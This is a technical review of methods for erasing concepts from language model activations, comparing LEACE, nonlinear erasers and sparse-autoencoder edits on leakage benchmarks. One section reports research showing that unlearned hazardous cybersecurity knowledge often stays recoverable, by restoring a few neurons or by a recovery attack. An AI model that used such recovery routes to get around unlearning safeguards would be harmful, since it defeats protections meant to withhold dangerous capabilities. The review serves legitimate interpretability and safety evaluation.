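Suppose that removing fever from a text lowers the predicted probability of flu by 0.30, and removing cough lowers it by 0.05. An eraser estimates these drops as 0.10 and 0.02. Its error distance is poor because the estimates are far too small, but it correctly ranks fever above cough.

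Across three datasets and five models, the best methods overall used matching, which estimates an effect from a similar existing text with a different value of the concept. These methods found similar texts by comparing representations from a model fine-tuned on the same data. Linear erasure ranked lower, but the benchmark uses LEACE only for disease detection, so it gives no evidence about how well LEACE would estimate the effect of changing one gender or occupation to another.

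Even for symptoms, the two procedures can measure different things. If one symptom causes another in LIBERTy's causal model, changing the first can also change the second in the rewritten text, but erasing the first from the activations may not change the second in the same way. Erasure could therefore measure a symptom's direct effect accurately but miss the total effect, which the benchmark uses as its reference.

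Rewriting the text also works on models whose activations are not public. Toker and colleagues used this approach on GPT-4o and found that its predictions changed very little when the demographic concepts in a text changed, which they suggest may be due to post-training.

### Lost answers and lost knowledge

Unlearning raises the opposite doubt, because the unwanted behaviour has gone but the knowledge may remain. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied public models that had undergone unlearning for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

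Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that Shone and Dunlap tested 23 model versions on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Under the standard scoring, accuracy fell towards chance while general performance held up. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 versions, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

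The methods that scored best on the standard test worked rather like a backdoor. After unlearning, certain neurons responded 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text, adding noise that kept the model from computing the answer properly. With other methods, such as gradient ascent, the model seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons recovered lost answers, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. Inc. Russia reports that the group contained a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons.

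Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) used an attack designed to recover hidden facts. For every method tested, the attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy whenever unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

These studies show why a fall in task accuracy is weak evidence of erasure. They tested changes to weights, so they do not show how LEACE or difference-in-means removal would perform. But an activation edit could also lower accuracy by adding noise, or by blocking an answer just before the output, without removing the information from earlier layers. Training new probes on those layers would check this directly.

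The count of 14 out of 23 does not measure whether the models could help someone carry out an attack, which Shone and Dunlap did not test. A correct answer may also rank first partly because it reads more plausibly than the others. Comparing the scores with those of a model that never saw the hazardous texts would help separate plausibility from knowledge.

Shone and Dunlap suspect that a method that truly removed hazardous knowledge might do badly on current tests, because the same neurons also support harmless abilities. They suggest isolating the knowledge during training instead, as gradient routing tries to do.

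## Do nonlinear erasure methods beat LEACE?

Several nonlinear methods beat LEACE when the test is a newly trained nonlinear probe. In the largest comparison, such a probe scored about 18 percentage points above chance after LEACE and close to chance after the best nonlinear method. But that comparison used only one small probe and did not measure whether the edits changed the models' behavior.

### What LEACE leaves behind

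Suppose an activation has a single coordinate $x$, normally distributed with mean 0 and with variance 1 for singular sentences and 4 for plural ones. The two classes are equally common. Their means are equal, so LEACE changes nothing. Logistic regression gives $x$ a weight of zero and does no better than a constant guess.

A nonlinear classifier can use the distance from zero instead, because large values are more often plural. Comparing the two normal densities shows that plural is the better guess when

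$$\tfrac12 e^{-x^2/8}>e^{-x^2/2},\quad\text{that is, when}\quad x^2>\tfrac83\ln 2\approx1.85,\quad\text{or}\quad |x|>1.36.$$

This rule is right for 82.6% of singular sentences and 49.7% of plural ones, so its accuracy is about 66%. Even a one-sided threshold, which predicts "plural" when $x>1.36$, is right 58% of the time. Both results are consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which covers loss, not accuracy.

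Small differences in variance add up across coordinates. If ten independent coordinates are all distributed like $x$, a classifier that uses the sum of their squares is about 93% accurate, while logistic regression still does no better than chance.

### Matching the covariances

The obvious remedy is to equalize the classes' covariances as well as their means. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extended the guardedness theorem to classifiers that use polynomials of the activation. Under cross-entropy loss, no polynomial of degree $N$ does better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same moments up to order $N$. The first-order moments are the means, and the second-order moments are the averages of products such as $x_1x_2$, so equalizing means and covariances prevents any quadratic classifier from beating a constant guess.

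They also derived the smallest edit that achieves this when the label is available, and called it QLEACE. In the one-coordinate example, it multiplies singular activations by 1.5 and plural ones by 0.75, which gives both classes a variance of 2.25. The mean squared change is 0.25. An affine edit that doesn't use the label has to multiply both classes by the same number, so it can equalise the variances only by deleting the coordinate. The mean squared change is then 2.5, ten times as large.

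Like oracle LEACE, QLEACE can write the label into the activations. For example, pixel values lie between fixed limits, and stretching each class differently gives each class its own limits. Quirke and Belrose tested this by training image classifiers from scratch on erased pictures. They measured how hard the data were to learn by the area under the curve of validation loss against training set size. On normalised pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, a simple feedforward network scored 7.14 without erasure, 8.49 after LEACE and 11.41 after QLEACE. The more sophisticated ConvNeXt V2 scored 5.09, 5.20 and 1.67, so QLEACE made the classes much easier for it to learn.

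ALF-QLEACE, a version without labels, runs LEACE and then repeatedly deletes the direction along which one class's covariance differs most from the average. It cannot add label information, but networks usually learned the resulting images more easily than images edited with LEACE alone, perhaps because deleting high-variance directions helps training. Quirke and Belrose urge caution with all quadratic methods and describe LEACE as reliable. They studied raw images, so their results do not show how these methods perform on language model activations.

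Avitan and colleagues use a similar step that deletes fewer directions. After LEACE, they compute the difference between the two class covariances, $\Delta\Sigma=\Sigma_1-\Sigma_0$, and delete the two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. They call this covariance matching, although any differences along other directions remain. With the ten coordinates above, deleting two would lower the best classifier's accuracy only from 93% to 91%. In their experiments, deleting more directions did not reduce leakage further and began to damage other concepts.

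Matching the classes' covariances still leaves differences in higher moments. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* tries to avoid choosing which moments to match by learning a projection that makes the classes' whole distributions hard to tell apart. The next three methods also target differences beyond the covariance.

### IGBP

Iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP) replaces INLP's linear probe with a small neural network. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, repeat two steps:

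1. Train a network $f$ to predict the concept, where $f(x)$ is the log-odds and $f(x)=0$ means that the network is undecided.
2. Move every activation towards the surface where $f(x)=0$:

$$x'=x-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}\nabla f(x).$$

The formula treats $f$ as locally linear and gives the shortest step that would bring it to zero. If $f$ is linear and has no offset, the step removes the activation's component along the probe's direction, which is one round of INLP.

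For the coordinate with variances 1 and 4, the ideal log-odds are proportional to $x^2-1.85$. An activation at 3 moves to 1.81 and one at 1 moves to 1.42, so both approach the boundary at 1.36. Repeating the step brings them closer, until their distance from zero no longer identifies the class. But the step can overshoot badly where the gradient is small. For example, an activation at 0.1 would land at about 9.3.

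Iskander and colleagues tested the method on word vectors labelled by gender bias. After erasure, they trained a new linear classifier and a new support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which can learn curved boundaries.

| Method | Linear classifier | Nonlinear classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| RLACE | 53.8% | 92.5% |
| Kernelized concept erasure | 60.0% | 96.2% |
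| IGBP | 56.6% | 69.9% |

The nonlinear classifier was of a different type from the network IGBP trains, so IGBP's advantage extended beyond the kind of probe it had been fitted against. IGBP damaged the word vectors about as much as the linear methods did. The correlation between word-vector similarity and human judgements fell from 0.400 to 0.387 with IGBP and to 0.389 with INLP. Iskander and colleagues did not test LEACE.

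Kernelized concept erasure did worst, although it is meant to be nonlinear. It maps activations to a fixed set of nonlinear features and runs a linear eraser on those. For example, if the features are $x$ and $x^2$, it can equalise the variances between classes but not the averages of $x^4$.

### Obliviator and the cost of erasure

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, try to make the edited activations statistically independent of the concept. They measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which they estimate from $n$ examples as

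$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH).$$

$K$ contains the similarity between every pair of activations, $L$ contains the similarity between their labels, and $H$ subtracts averages. The score is high when similar activations tend to have the same label. In the one-coordinate example, two activations near zero are similar and likely to both be labeled singular, so HSIC detects the concept even though the class means are equal. With suitable similarity functions, the true HSIC is zero only if the activation and the concept are independent.

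No formula gives the edit that minimises HSIC while keeping other information, so Obliviator approaches it in rounds:

1. Train a small network to rewrite the activations so that they depend less on the concept. The same training rewards dependence on the original activations, on the current ones, and on the labels of a task to preserve, if the researcher has them.
2. Among smooth functions of the rewritten activations that have zero covariance with the concept, choose those that covary most with the information to keep. The values of these functions become the activations for the next round.

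After each round, the researchers measure accuracy on the preserved task. They also measure leakage, which is the highest accuracy that any of several nonlinear classifiers achieves on the concept. Plotting the two against each other shows how much task accuracy falls with each further reduction in leakage.

On three datasets, Obliviator reduced leakage from BERT's activations to close to chance. The best competing method left leakage 12 to 14 percentage points above chance when BERT had been fine-tuned on the task, and 8 to 12 points above chance on the original BERT. The competing methods included INLP and several nonlinear methods, but not LEACE.

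Hiding gender in biographies lowered accuracy for profession noticeably with BERT, but only mildly with DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat when Obliviator could use the profession labels. Akbari and colleagues conclude that much of this loss reflects how a model represents gender and profession, and need not reflect a link between them in the world. This plausibly explains the difference between the models, but if gender and profession correlate in the test data, the earlier limit $A\le1+L-a$ applies to every model.

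In another experiment, they increased the correlation between race and sentiment, and erasing race then harmed sentiment prediction more. They attribute this to a biased estimate of HSIC. The correlation itself would also increase the harm on any test data that share it.

Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions from its input. When it does, a researcher can train probes on the output but cannot put it back into the model, which rules out the behavioural tests of the previous section.

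### MANCE

Avitan and colleagues start from the idea that natural activations occupy only a small part of the space, near a curved surface, or manifold. They estimate that activations for sycophancy vary locally along only 34 to 53 dimensions, in spaces with hundreds or thousands. An edit that leaves this surface may damage other concepts, so MANCE tries to move activations only along it:

1. Train a neural network to predict the concept, and compute the gradient of its prediction at each activation.
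2. Find the nearest neighbours of that activation among the unedited ones, and use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the neighbours vary most.
3. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies in those directions, and give more weight to the directions in which the neighbours vary more.
4. Move the activation along the result by at most a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.
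5. Repeat for 60 rounds, training a new network every eight rounds.

The variant MANCE+ runs LEACE first, and the variant MANCE++ runs both LEACE and covariance matching first. The later steps move each activation differently, which can make the class means unequal again, so LEACE's exact guarantee no longer applies to the final result.

### The head-to-head comparison

Avitan and colleagues compared these methods with LEACE in 119 settings. Of these, 39 use text and combine three concepts with 13 language models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma-2, Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Mistral families, which have between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters. All the text activations come from the middle layer. Each concept has its own preserved concept:

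- For sycophancy, the preserved concept is which answer a person prefers.
- For the gender of a biography's subject, it is profession.
- For the safety of a response, it is helpfulness.

The researchers fitted each eraser on 7,200 examples. They then trained a new network with one hidden layer of 128 units on the edited activations and tested it on 2,400 others. Leakage is this network's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the majority class.

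For methods that work in rounds, the table reports the round with the least leakage among those that lowered accuracy on the preserved concept by no more than a set limit. For each of two limits, it shows in how many of the 39 settings each method stayed within the limit. It also gives the average leakage across those settings, in percentage points, and the number of them in which the method brought leakage to within half a point of chance.

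| Method | Leakage, 1-point limit | At chance / within limit | Leakage, 5-point limit | At chance / within limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 / 38 | 18.6 | 5 / 39 |
| LEACE + covariance matching | 9.6 | 12 / 30 | 8.9 | 16 / 38 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 / 38 | 13.7 | 8 / 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 4 / 37 | 9.4 | 4 / 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 / 39 | 4.0 | 13 / 39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 13 / 35 | 1.8 | 24 / 39 |
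| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 23 / 38 | 0.7 | 29 / 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 / 33 | 0.0 | 34 / 38 |

LEACE left the most leakage but rarely harmed the preserved concept. Deleting two more directions, which is also a closed-form step, halved the leakage and removed about half of LEACE's disadvantage against the best method. Under the strictest limit, MANCE+ did better than MANCE++ because covariance matching alone reached the limit in several settings.

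The next table gives the new network's accuracy for each concept, with the change in accuracy for the preserved concept in brackets. The MANCE++ figures use the five-point limit.

| Concept | Majority guess | LEACE | LEACE + covariance matching | MANCE++ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% (0.0) | 56.3% (−0.9) | 56.0% (−0.4) |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% (+0.2) | 68.7% (−1.6) | 53.9% (−1.4) |
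| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% (+0.8) | 62.5% (+0.8) | 51.2% (0.0) |

Covariance matching was almost enough to erase sycophancy. In Mistral-7B, it lowered the network's accuracy from 92.0% after LEACE to 55.1%, exactly the majority rate. INLP also came within 0.3 points of chance there, probably because it deletes many more directions than LEACE and some of them carried the difference in spread. Gender was harder to erase. MANCE++ reduced accuracy to chance in only 3 of the 13 models with the one-point limit, but in 12 with the five-point limit.

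The other 80 settings use CLIP image embeddings, with 40 facial attributes as targets. For each target, the researchers tried to preserve either the five attributes least correlated with it or the five most correlated. With a three-point limit and the least correlated attributes, leakage averaged 6.4 points after LEACE and 0.0 after MANCE++. With the most correlated attributes, it averaged 6.2 points after LEACE and 2.6 after MANCE++. In that case, MANCE++ stayed within the limit for 34 of the 40 targets and LEACE for 37. MANCE++ therefore had a smaller advantage over LEACE, and its damage was harder to control, when the preserved attributes were more correlated with the target.

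MANCE is also slower than LEACE. In one setting on an NVIDIA B200, LEACE took 3.7 seconds and MANCE++ took about eight minutes. For new text, LEACE then only has to apply one affine map, whereas MANCE has to find each new activation's neighbours among stored activations.

### How strong is the evidence for MANCE?

The final network was weaker than the networks MANCE had trained against. It had 128 hidden units and at most 200 training steps, compared with 512 units and 800 steps inside MANCE. Its training could also stop early if the validation score didn't improve.

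For gender in Gemma-3-12B, the network's accuracy was 53.9% after LEACE, exactly the majority rate, but 60.6% after LEACE followed by covariance matching. Covariance matching uses only LEACE's output, so it cannot add information about gender. The network trained after LEACE therefore probably missed information that a better one would have found. Many of the other scores also equal the majority rate exactly, which is what a network scores if it always gives the same answer.

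The choice of round may also favour the iterative methods, because Avitan and colleagues appear to have chosen it using the same test examples as for the final score. MANCE had up to 60 attempts to score near chance, compared with one for LEACE. With 2,400 examples, a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard deviation of about one point, so choosing the best round could explain a small advantage but not one of 18 points. The image tests used only 300 examples, so a difference of half a point is fewer than two images.

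The results for Obliviator are inconsistent. It stays within the one-point limit in all 39 settings in the main comparison but in only 13 in another table, with zero leakage in those 13. MANCE++'s lead over Obliviator is therefore less certain than its lead over LEACE.

To test whether the manifold matters, Avitan and colleagues built AmbCE++, a variant that follows the full gradient. With the one-point limit, it left 5.7 points of leakage and only 20 settings stayed within the limit. With the five-point limit, it left 10.0 points and only 32 settings stayed within the limit. They conclude that the manifold constraint, and not just the preprocessing or the nonlinear probe, explains MANCE's success.

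But the variant changes the step size as well as the direction. Both methods use the update

$$x'=x-\lambda\,(x\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u,$$

where $\hat u$ is the direction of the edit. MANCE sets $\lambda$ separately for each activation to respect the cap on distance. AmbCE++ has no cap and always uses 29.31, the average $\lambda$ from MANCE++. Suppose the cap is 1, and two activations have components of 0.02 and 0.5 along $\hat u$. MANCE uses $\lambda=50$ for the first and $\lambda=2$ for the second, so both move by 1. If both used the average of 26, the first would move by 0.52 and the second by 13. Such large moves could explain much of the variant's damage, so the experiment does not isolate the manifold constraint. A cleaner one would keep the cap and drop only the projection onto the neighbours' directions.

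In 2026, another group had language model agents invent erasure algorithms, and claims that some of these algorithms beat LEACE against nonlinear probes with equally targeted edits. This result is self-reported. An automated search against a fixed score could also produce an eraser that defeats one kind of probe without removing the concept, so it is especially important to test these algorithms with kinds of probes that the search didn't use.

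### Is a linear eraser enough in practice?

One defense of LEACE is that nonlinear leakage is harmless if the model uses the concept linearly. This argument is most convincing near the output, where the model turns activations into word scores with a matrix multiplication. It is also convincing for anyone who will train only a linear classifier on the erased activations.

The reply is weaker at earlier layers of a transformer, because later nonlinear layers can make an erased concept linearly readable again. For example, a unit that replaces negative values with 0 would turn the variances of 1 and 4 into means of 0.40 and 0.80. Attention also multiplies pairs of linear readouts, which makes its scores quadratic in the activations.

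Avitan and colleagues measured only what probes could detect, so the comparison above cannot show that the models would have used the information LEACE left behind. A new nonlinear probe is trained to find that information, while the model's weights stay fixed. To test whether a model uses it, a researcher could put both sets of edited activations back into the model. If MANCE++ changes a concept-dependent behaviour more than LEACE does, and a control edit of the same size does not, the model was probably using nonlinear information.

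Conversely, a concept can remain in the activations even when every probe a researcher tries fails to detect it. Suppose 20 coordinates are each $-1$ or $1$ at random, and a sentence is plural when their product is 1. Any 19 of the coordinates carry no information about grammatical number, so all moments below order 20 match between singular and plural sentences, and by Quirke and Belrose's theorem no polynomial of degree 19 or less does better than a constant guess. A small network trained on a few thousand examples would almost certainly fail too, although anyone who knows the rule can recover number perfectly by multiplying the coordinates.

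Real activations are unlikely to hide a concept so thoroughly, but measured leakage does depend on the probe and how long it is trained. After INLP on word vectors, Iskander and colleagues' RBF classifier recovered gender more accurately than the small neural network in the original INLP experiments. In Quirke and Belrose's experiments with QLEACE, the loss of some advanced image networks stayed high for about 16 passes through the data, then dropped below that of networks trained on unedited images. Stopping after ten passes would have made the erasure look successful.

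## Do sparse autoencoders and other learned features beat difference-in-means?

No published comparison appears to show a sparse autoencoder (SAE) erasing a concept better than difference-in-means removal or LEACE. The closest evidence is a benchmark on detecting concepts and adding them to a model's output, where difference-in-means did better than SAEs. Researchers testing removal have mostly compared SAEs with one another or with single neurons, which are easier to beat.

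### Erasing a concept with an SAE

An SAE rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of learned features. The encoder computes a strength $z_i$ for each feature, and the decoder adds up the features' directions $d_i$:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i z_i d_i.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak or negative values to zero. Training needs no concept labels and rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat x$ that uses few active features. After training, people or language models describe what each feature responds to.

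To erase a concept, a researcher does the following:

1. Encode the activation.
2. Choose a set $S$ of features tied to the concept.
3. Set their strengths to zero, or reduce them.
4. Decode the result.
5. Add back the reconstruction error $x-\hat x$, which is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to capture.

When the strengths are zero, the whole procedure reduces to the formula in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026):

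$$x'=x-\sum_{i\in S}z_i d_i.$$

Without step 5, the edit would also delete everything the SAE reconstructs badly. For this reason, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for SAEs, restores the SAE's reconstruction error in its removal tests. It does not restore the error in another test, which swaps facts about cities and people, because doing so often lowered scores by about 0.02.

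Zeroing one SAE feature resembles applying LEACE to a two-class concept, since both measure the activation along one direction and subtract along another. The SAE uses the feature's encoder direction to measure and its decoder direction to subtract. But it subtracts nothing when the feature is inactive, and it learns both directions without labels, so zeroing the feature isn't guaranteed to make the class means equal.

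The leftover difference is easy to write down. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the classes in the mean strength of feature $i$, and let $\Delta_e$ be the difference in their mean reconstruction error. Before the edit, the difference between the class means is

$$\delta=\sum_i\Delta_i d_i+\Delta_e,$$

and after the edit the class means differ by

$$\delta-\sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i d_i.$$

A new linear probe can still detect the concept unless the chosen features account for all of $\delta$. Step 5 adds the reconstruction error back, so any part of the concept in that error survives.

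SAE training makes it hard to find every relevant feature. Karvonen and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a feature for words starting with S might activate on only 95% of such words because more specific features activate on the rest. Similarly, a "plural" feature could fail to activate on "kids" if a separate "kids" feature already includes the plural direction. Zeroing the "plural" feature would then leave grammatical number readable wherever "kids" appears.

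### Choosing the features

Researchers rank features by how well their descriptions match the concept, how much their strength differs between the classes, or how much they contribute to a probe's score. In the probe method, the contribution of feature $i$ depends on how much its strength varies with the concept and how closely its direction $d_i$ aligns with the probe's weights.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) tested whether a language model should also filter the chosen features for relevance. Removal scores with and without the filter correlated at 0.81, so the unfiltered version, which takes much less compute, was a good substitute for comparing SAEs.

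A probe that reads only one token can miss features that affect the model's answer. Suppose the probe reads the last token of a biography, and a feature is active only on the word "she". The feature is zero at the last token, so it contributes nothing to the probe's score. Zeroing it at "she" could still change the model's answer, because attention carries the information to later tokens. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined 548 feature-task pairs in which zeroing the feature had a non-negligible effect. In 213 of them, the feature was never active at the last token, the only one the probe read.

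The number of features zeroed also affects the comparison, because zeroing 500 features can change an activation along up to 500 directions, while difference-in-means removal changes it along one. Karvonen and colleagues test sets of 5 to 500 features and focus on sets of 20, which are small enough for a person to inspect. *Decodability is Not Causality* compares feature sets chosen by a probe, by gradients and by a trained mask, with the same number of random features as a control. The mask selected 30 features, but the experiment zeroed only the top 16 to match the size of the other sets.

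### SAEBench's removal tests

Two of the tests in SAEBench measure removal. The first, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with a probe that has learned the wrong thing:

1. Train a linear probe to distinguish professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. The probe learns to use gender as well as profession.
2. Train a second probe to predict gender, and choose the features that contribute most to it.
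3. Zero those features, and test the first probe on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses.

The score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{edited}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where the terms are the first probe's accuracy after the edit, its accuracy before the edit, and the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If these are 74%, 60% and 95%, the edit recovers 0.40 of the lost accuracy.

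The second test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), trains a separate probe for each of several classes, such as accountant and dentist. It then zeroes the features for one class. The score is the drop in accuracy for that class's probe minus the average drop for the other probes. If the accountant probe loses 30 percentage points and the others lose an average of 4, the score is 0.26.

Neither test measures leakage, because researchers don't retrain the probes after the edit. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) states this for SCR but still uses both tests.

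Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. On Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on both tests across the usual range of sparsity. These SAEs learn broad and specific features together in a hierarchy, which seems to stop broad concepts from splitting into many narrow features. With most other designs, larger dictionaries scored worse on SCR. Matryoshka SAEs had no such advantage on Pythia.

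The charts include a baseline that replaces SAE features with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. They omit difference-in-means and LEACE, although SCR already supplies the gender labels that both need. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks.

A small example suggests how strong the missing difference-in-means baseline could be. Let an activation have one coordinate for gender and one for profession, each $-1$ or $1$. The biased probe adds the two coordinates. On balanced data, it is right when they agree and at chance when they cancel, so its accuracy is 75%. Removing the difference-in-means direction for gender leaves only the profession coordinate, which raises accuracy to 100% and gives an SCR score of 1. Real activations are messier, but an SAE that used 20 features and scored lower than this one-direction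 edit would show no benefit over it.

#### Are the tests reliable?

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP. He ran both tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. With 50 zeroed features, TPP averaged 0.094, and two SAEs' scores would have to differ by at least 0.083 to tell them apart from one run of each. With 500 zeroed features, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that training made them worse.

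Chanin also built synthetic activations from known features, so he could construct a perfect SAE. When he zeroed ten features, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one on SCR. The correlation between SCR and how well an SAE had recovered the true features was 0.65 with ten zeroed features and −0.64 with 500. One possible reason is that a perfect SAE stores the unwanted concept in a single feature, so zeroing ten also deletes nine others, which may include the feature for the concept that the probe is supposed to keep.

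These results weaken the case for Matryoshka SAEs as erasers. Seed noise alone probably doesn't explain their lead on SCR, since Karvonen and colleagues reported margins of 30–40% for hierarchical designs. A more serious problem is that a higher score may not mean better features.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between SAEs and difference-in-means. It tests instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma-2-9B (layers 20 and 31). For each of these four layers, it takes 500 concepts from the feature descriptions in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs.

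GPT-4o mini wrote responses that expressed each concept, and the Gemma models' ordinary responses served as negative examples. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples for detection, including difficult negatives that used a related word in a different sense.

The detection metric is the AUROC of the scores each method gave the passages. For steering, the researchers added each method's direction to the activations while the model answered instructions. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. The table shows averages over the four sites.

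| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE, feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction that both detects the concept and makes the model more likely to write the positive examples. For prompting, they asked a language model either to rate whether the concept was present or to write an instruction for Gemma to include it.

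Difference-in-means beat the SAEs at steering, mainly in the earlier layers. At layer 10 of the smaller model it scored 0.297 and the SAE scored 0.177, but at layer 20 the scores were 0.178 and 0.151. All four scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2.

Much of the SAEs' disadvantage at detection comes from the choice of feature. The ordinary SAE method uses the feature whose description supplied the concept, but automatic descriptions are often wrong or too shallow. When Wu and colleagues instead chose the feature that best separated the 144 training examples, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing 90% of the gap to difference-in-means. Even so, a classifier that used only word counts, without the model's activations, reached 0.914.

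The SAEs were also at a disadvantage on Gemma-2-2B because Wu and colleagues used ones trained on the base model. No SAEs existed for the instruction-tuned version.

AxBench is only indirect evidence about erasure because it never removes a concept, and its ranking of methods can't be assumed to hold for erasure. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as difference-in-means but steered less than half as well. Using labels to choose SAE features also improved detection but not steering. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore be a poor one for editing, as the earlier comparison of probe directions and difference-in-means also showed.

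### Adding a concept without spoiling the text

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) examines how far researchers can change a feature before the model's writing becomes incoherent. In the 2025 version, they tested GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on 210 open-ended prompts, such as the start of a sentence about a favourite scientist. They tried to make the models mention ten topics, including coffee, chess and yoga.

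They treated each method as an encoder that turns an activation into readable features and a decoder that turns those features back into an activation after the researcher raises one of them. The methods included two "lenses", which translate an activation into scores for words in the model's vocabulary, as well as SAEs, linear probes, steering vectors (differences in means between contrasting sentences) and, for Gemma, ReFT-r1.

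An intervention succeeded if the topic appeared in the text. Llama-3.1-8B rated the text's coherence, and its ratings agreed well with those of human raters. At coherence close to that of unedited text, the two lenses succeeded about 50% and 60% of the time. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed larger edits and had a worse trade-off between success and coherence. Every method did worse than asking the model to discuss the topic, where that was possible.

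The lenses have an advantage on this task because success depends on producing particular words, and a lens can raise the score of exactly those words. The study also tested three more complex concepts. The lenses had no feature for one of them, writing in French, and no method based on activations worked consistently across the three concepts and the models.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that inaccurate feature descriptions hurt the SAEs' results. For example, one feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes represented beans instead. The probes classified every training and test example correctly, but they apparently relied partly on properties that happened to accompany the topic.

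The SAEs were also at a disadvantage because this experiment didn't add the reconstruction error back, so passing an activation through an SAE changed the activation even when no feature was raised.

These results concern adding a concept, and a method that does this well may not be good at removing one. For example, raising one coffee feature can be enough to make a model mention coffee, but erasing coffee requires finding every feature that represents it.

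### Suppressing SAE features and neurons

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) did test removal in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They compared edits to SAE features with the same edits to neurons (the individual coordinates of an activation) in Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1, using five datasets with concepts such as nouns, sports news and particular emotions.

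Full masking sets every chosen neuron or feature to zero. Partial suppression reduces it by an amount that depends on how strongly it is associated with the concept. Fereidouni and colleagues introduced a partial method called attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP), which works as follows:

1. Estimate how the strength of each neuron or feature is distributed within each class.
2. For a new value $x$, calculate the probability $\pi(x)$ that it came from the target class, treating all classes as equally common.
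3. Multiply the value by $1-\pi(x)$, unless it lies more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target class's mean.

For example, if a value is four times as likely under sports news as under the other classes combined, then $\pi(x)=0.8$ and APP keeps a fifth of the value. APP would barely change a value that is rare in sports news.

The researchers scored each edit by the fall in accuracy on the target class minus the average fall on the other classes. They also measured the increase in perplexity. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B on two datasets, using an SAE with about 65,000 features, an average of 93 of which are active.

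| Edit | Part of speech: score | Part of speech: perplexity increase | News topic: score | News topic: perplexity increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neurons, full masking | 0.12 | 22.9 | 0.10 | 16.9 |
| Neurons, APP | 0.22 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| SAE features, full masking | 0.00 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 4.8 |
| SAE features, APP | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.2 |

Each method was compared on SAE features and on neurons 40 times, across four SAEs, all five datasets, and two measures (accuracy and confidence). APP was more selective on SAE features in 38 of the 40 comparisons. AURA, an earlier partial method that reduces each feature by a fixed factor, was more selective on SAE features in all 40. Full masking was more selective on SAE features in only 19.

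The SAE's advantage therefore depended on which edit was used. Fereidouni and colleagues explain that even SAE features respond to several concepts, though often at different strengths. APP can use those differences, which full masking ignores.

Neurons are a weaker baseline than difference-in-means or LEACE, so an SAE could easily beat neurons and still lose to difference-in-means. Suppose the means of two classes differ equally on each of 100 neurons. Zeroing ten of those neurons removes only 10% of the squared distance between the means, along with everything else the ten neurons represent. Difference-in-means removal eliminates the whole distance by removing a single direction that combines all 100 neurons.

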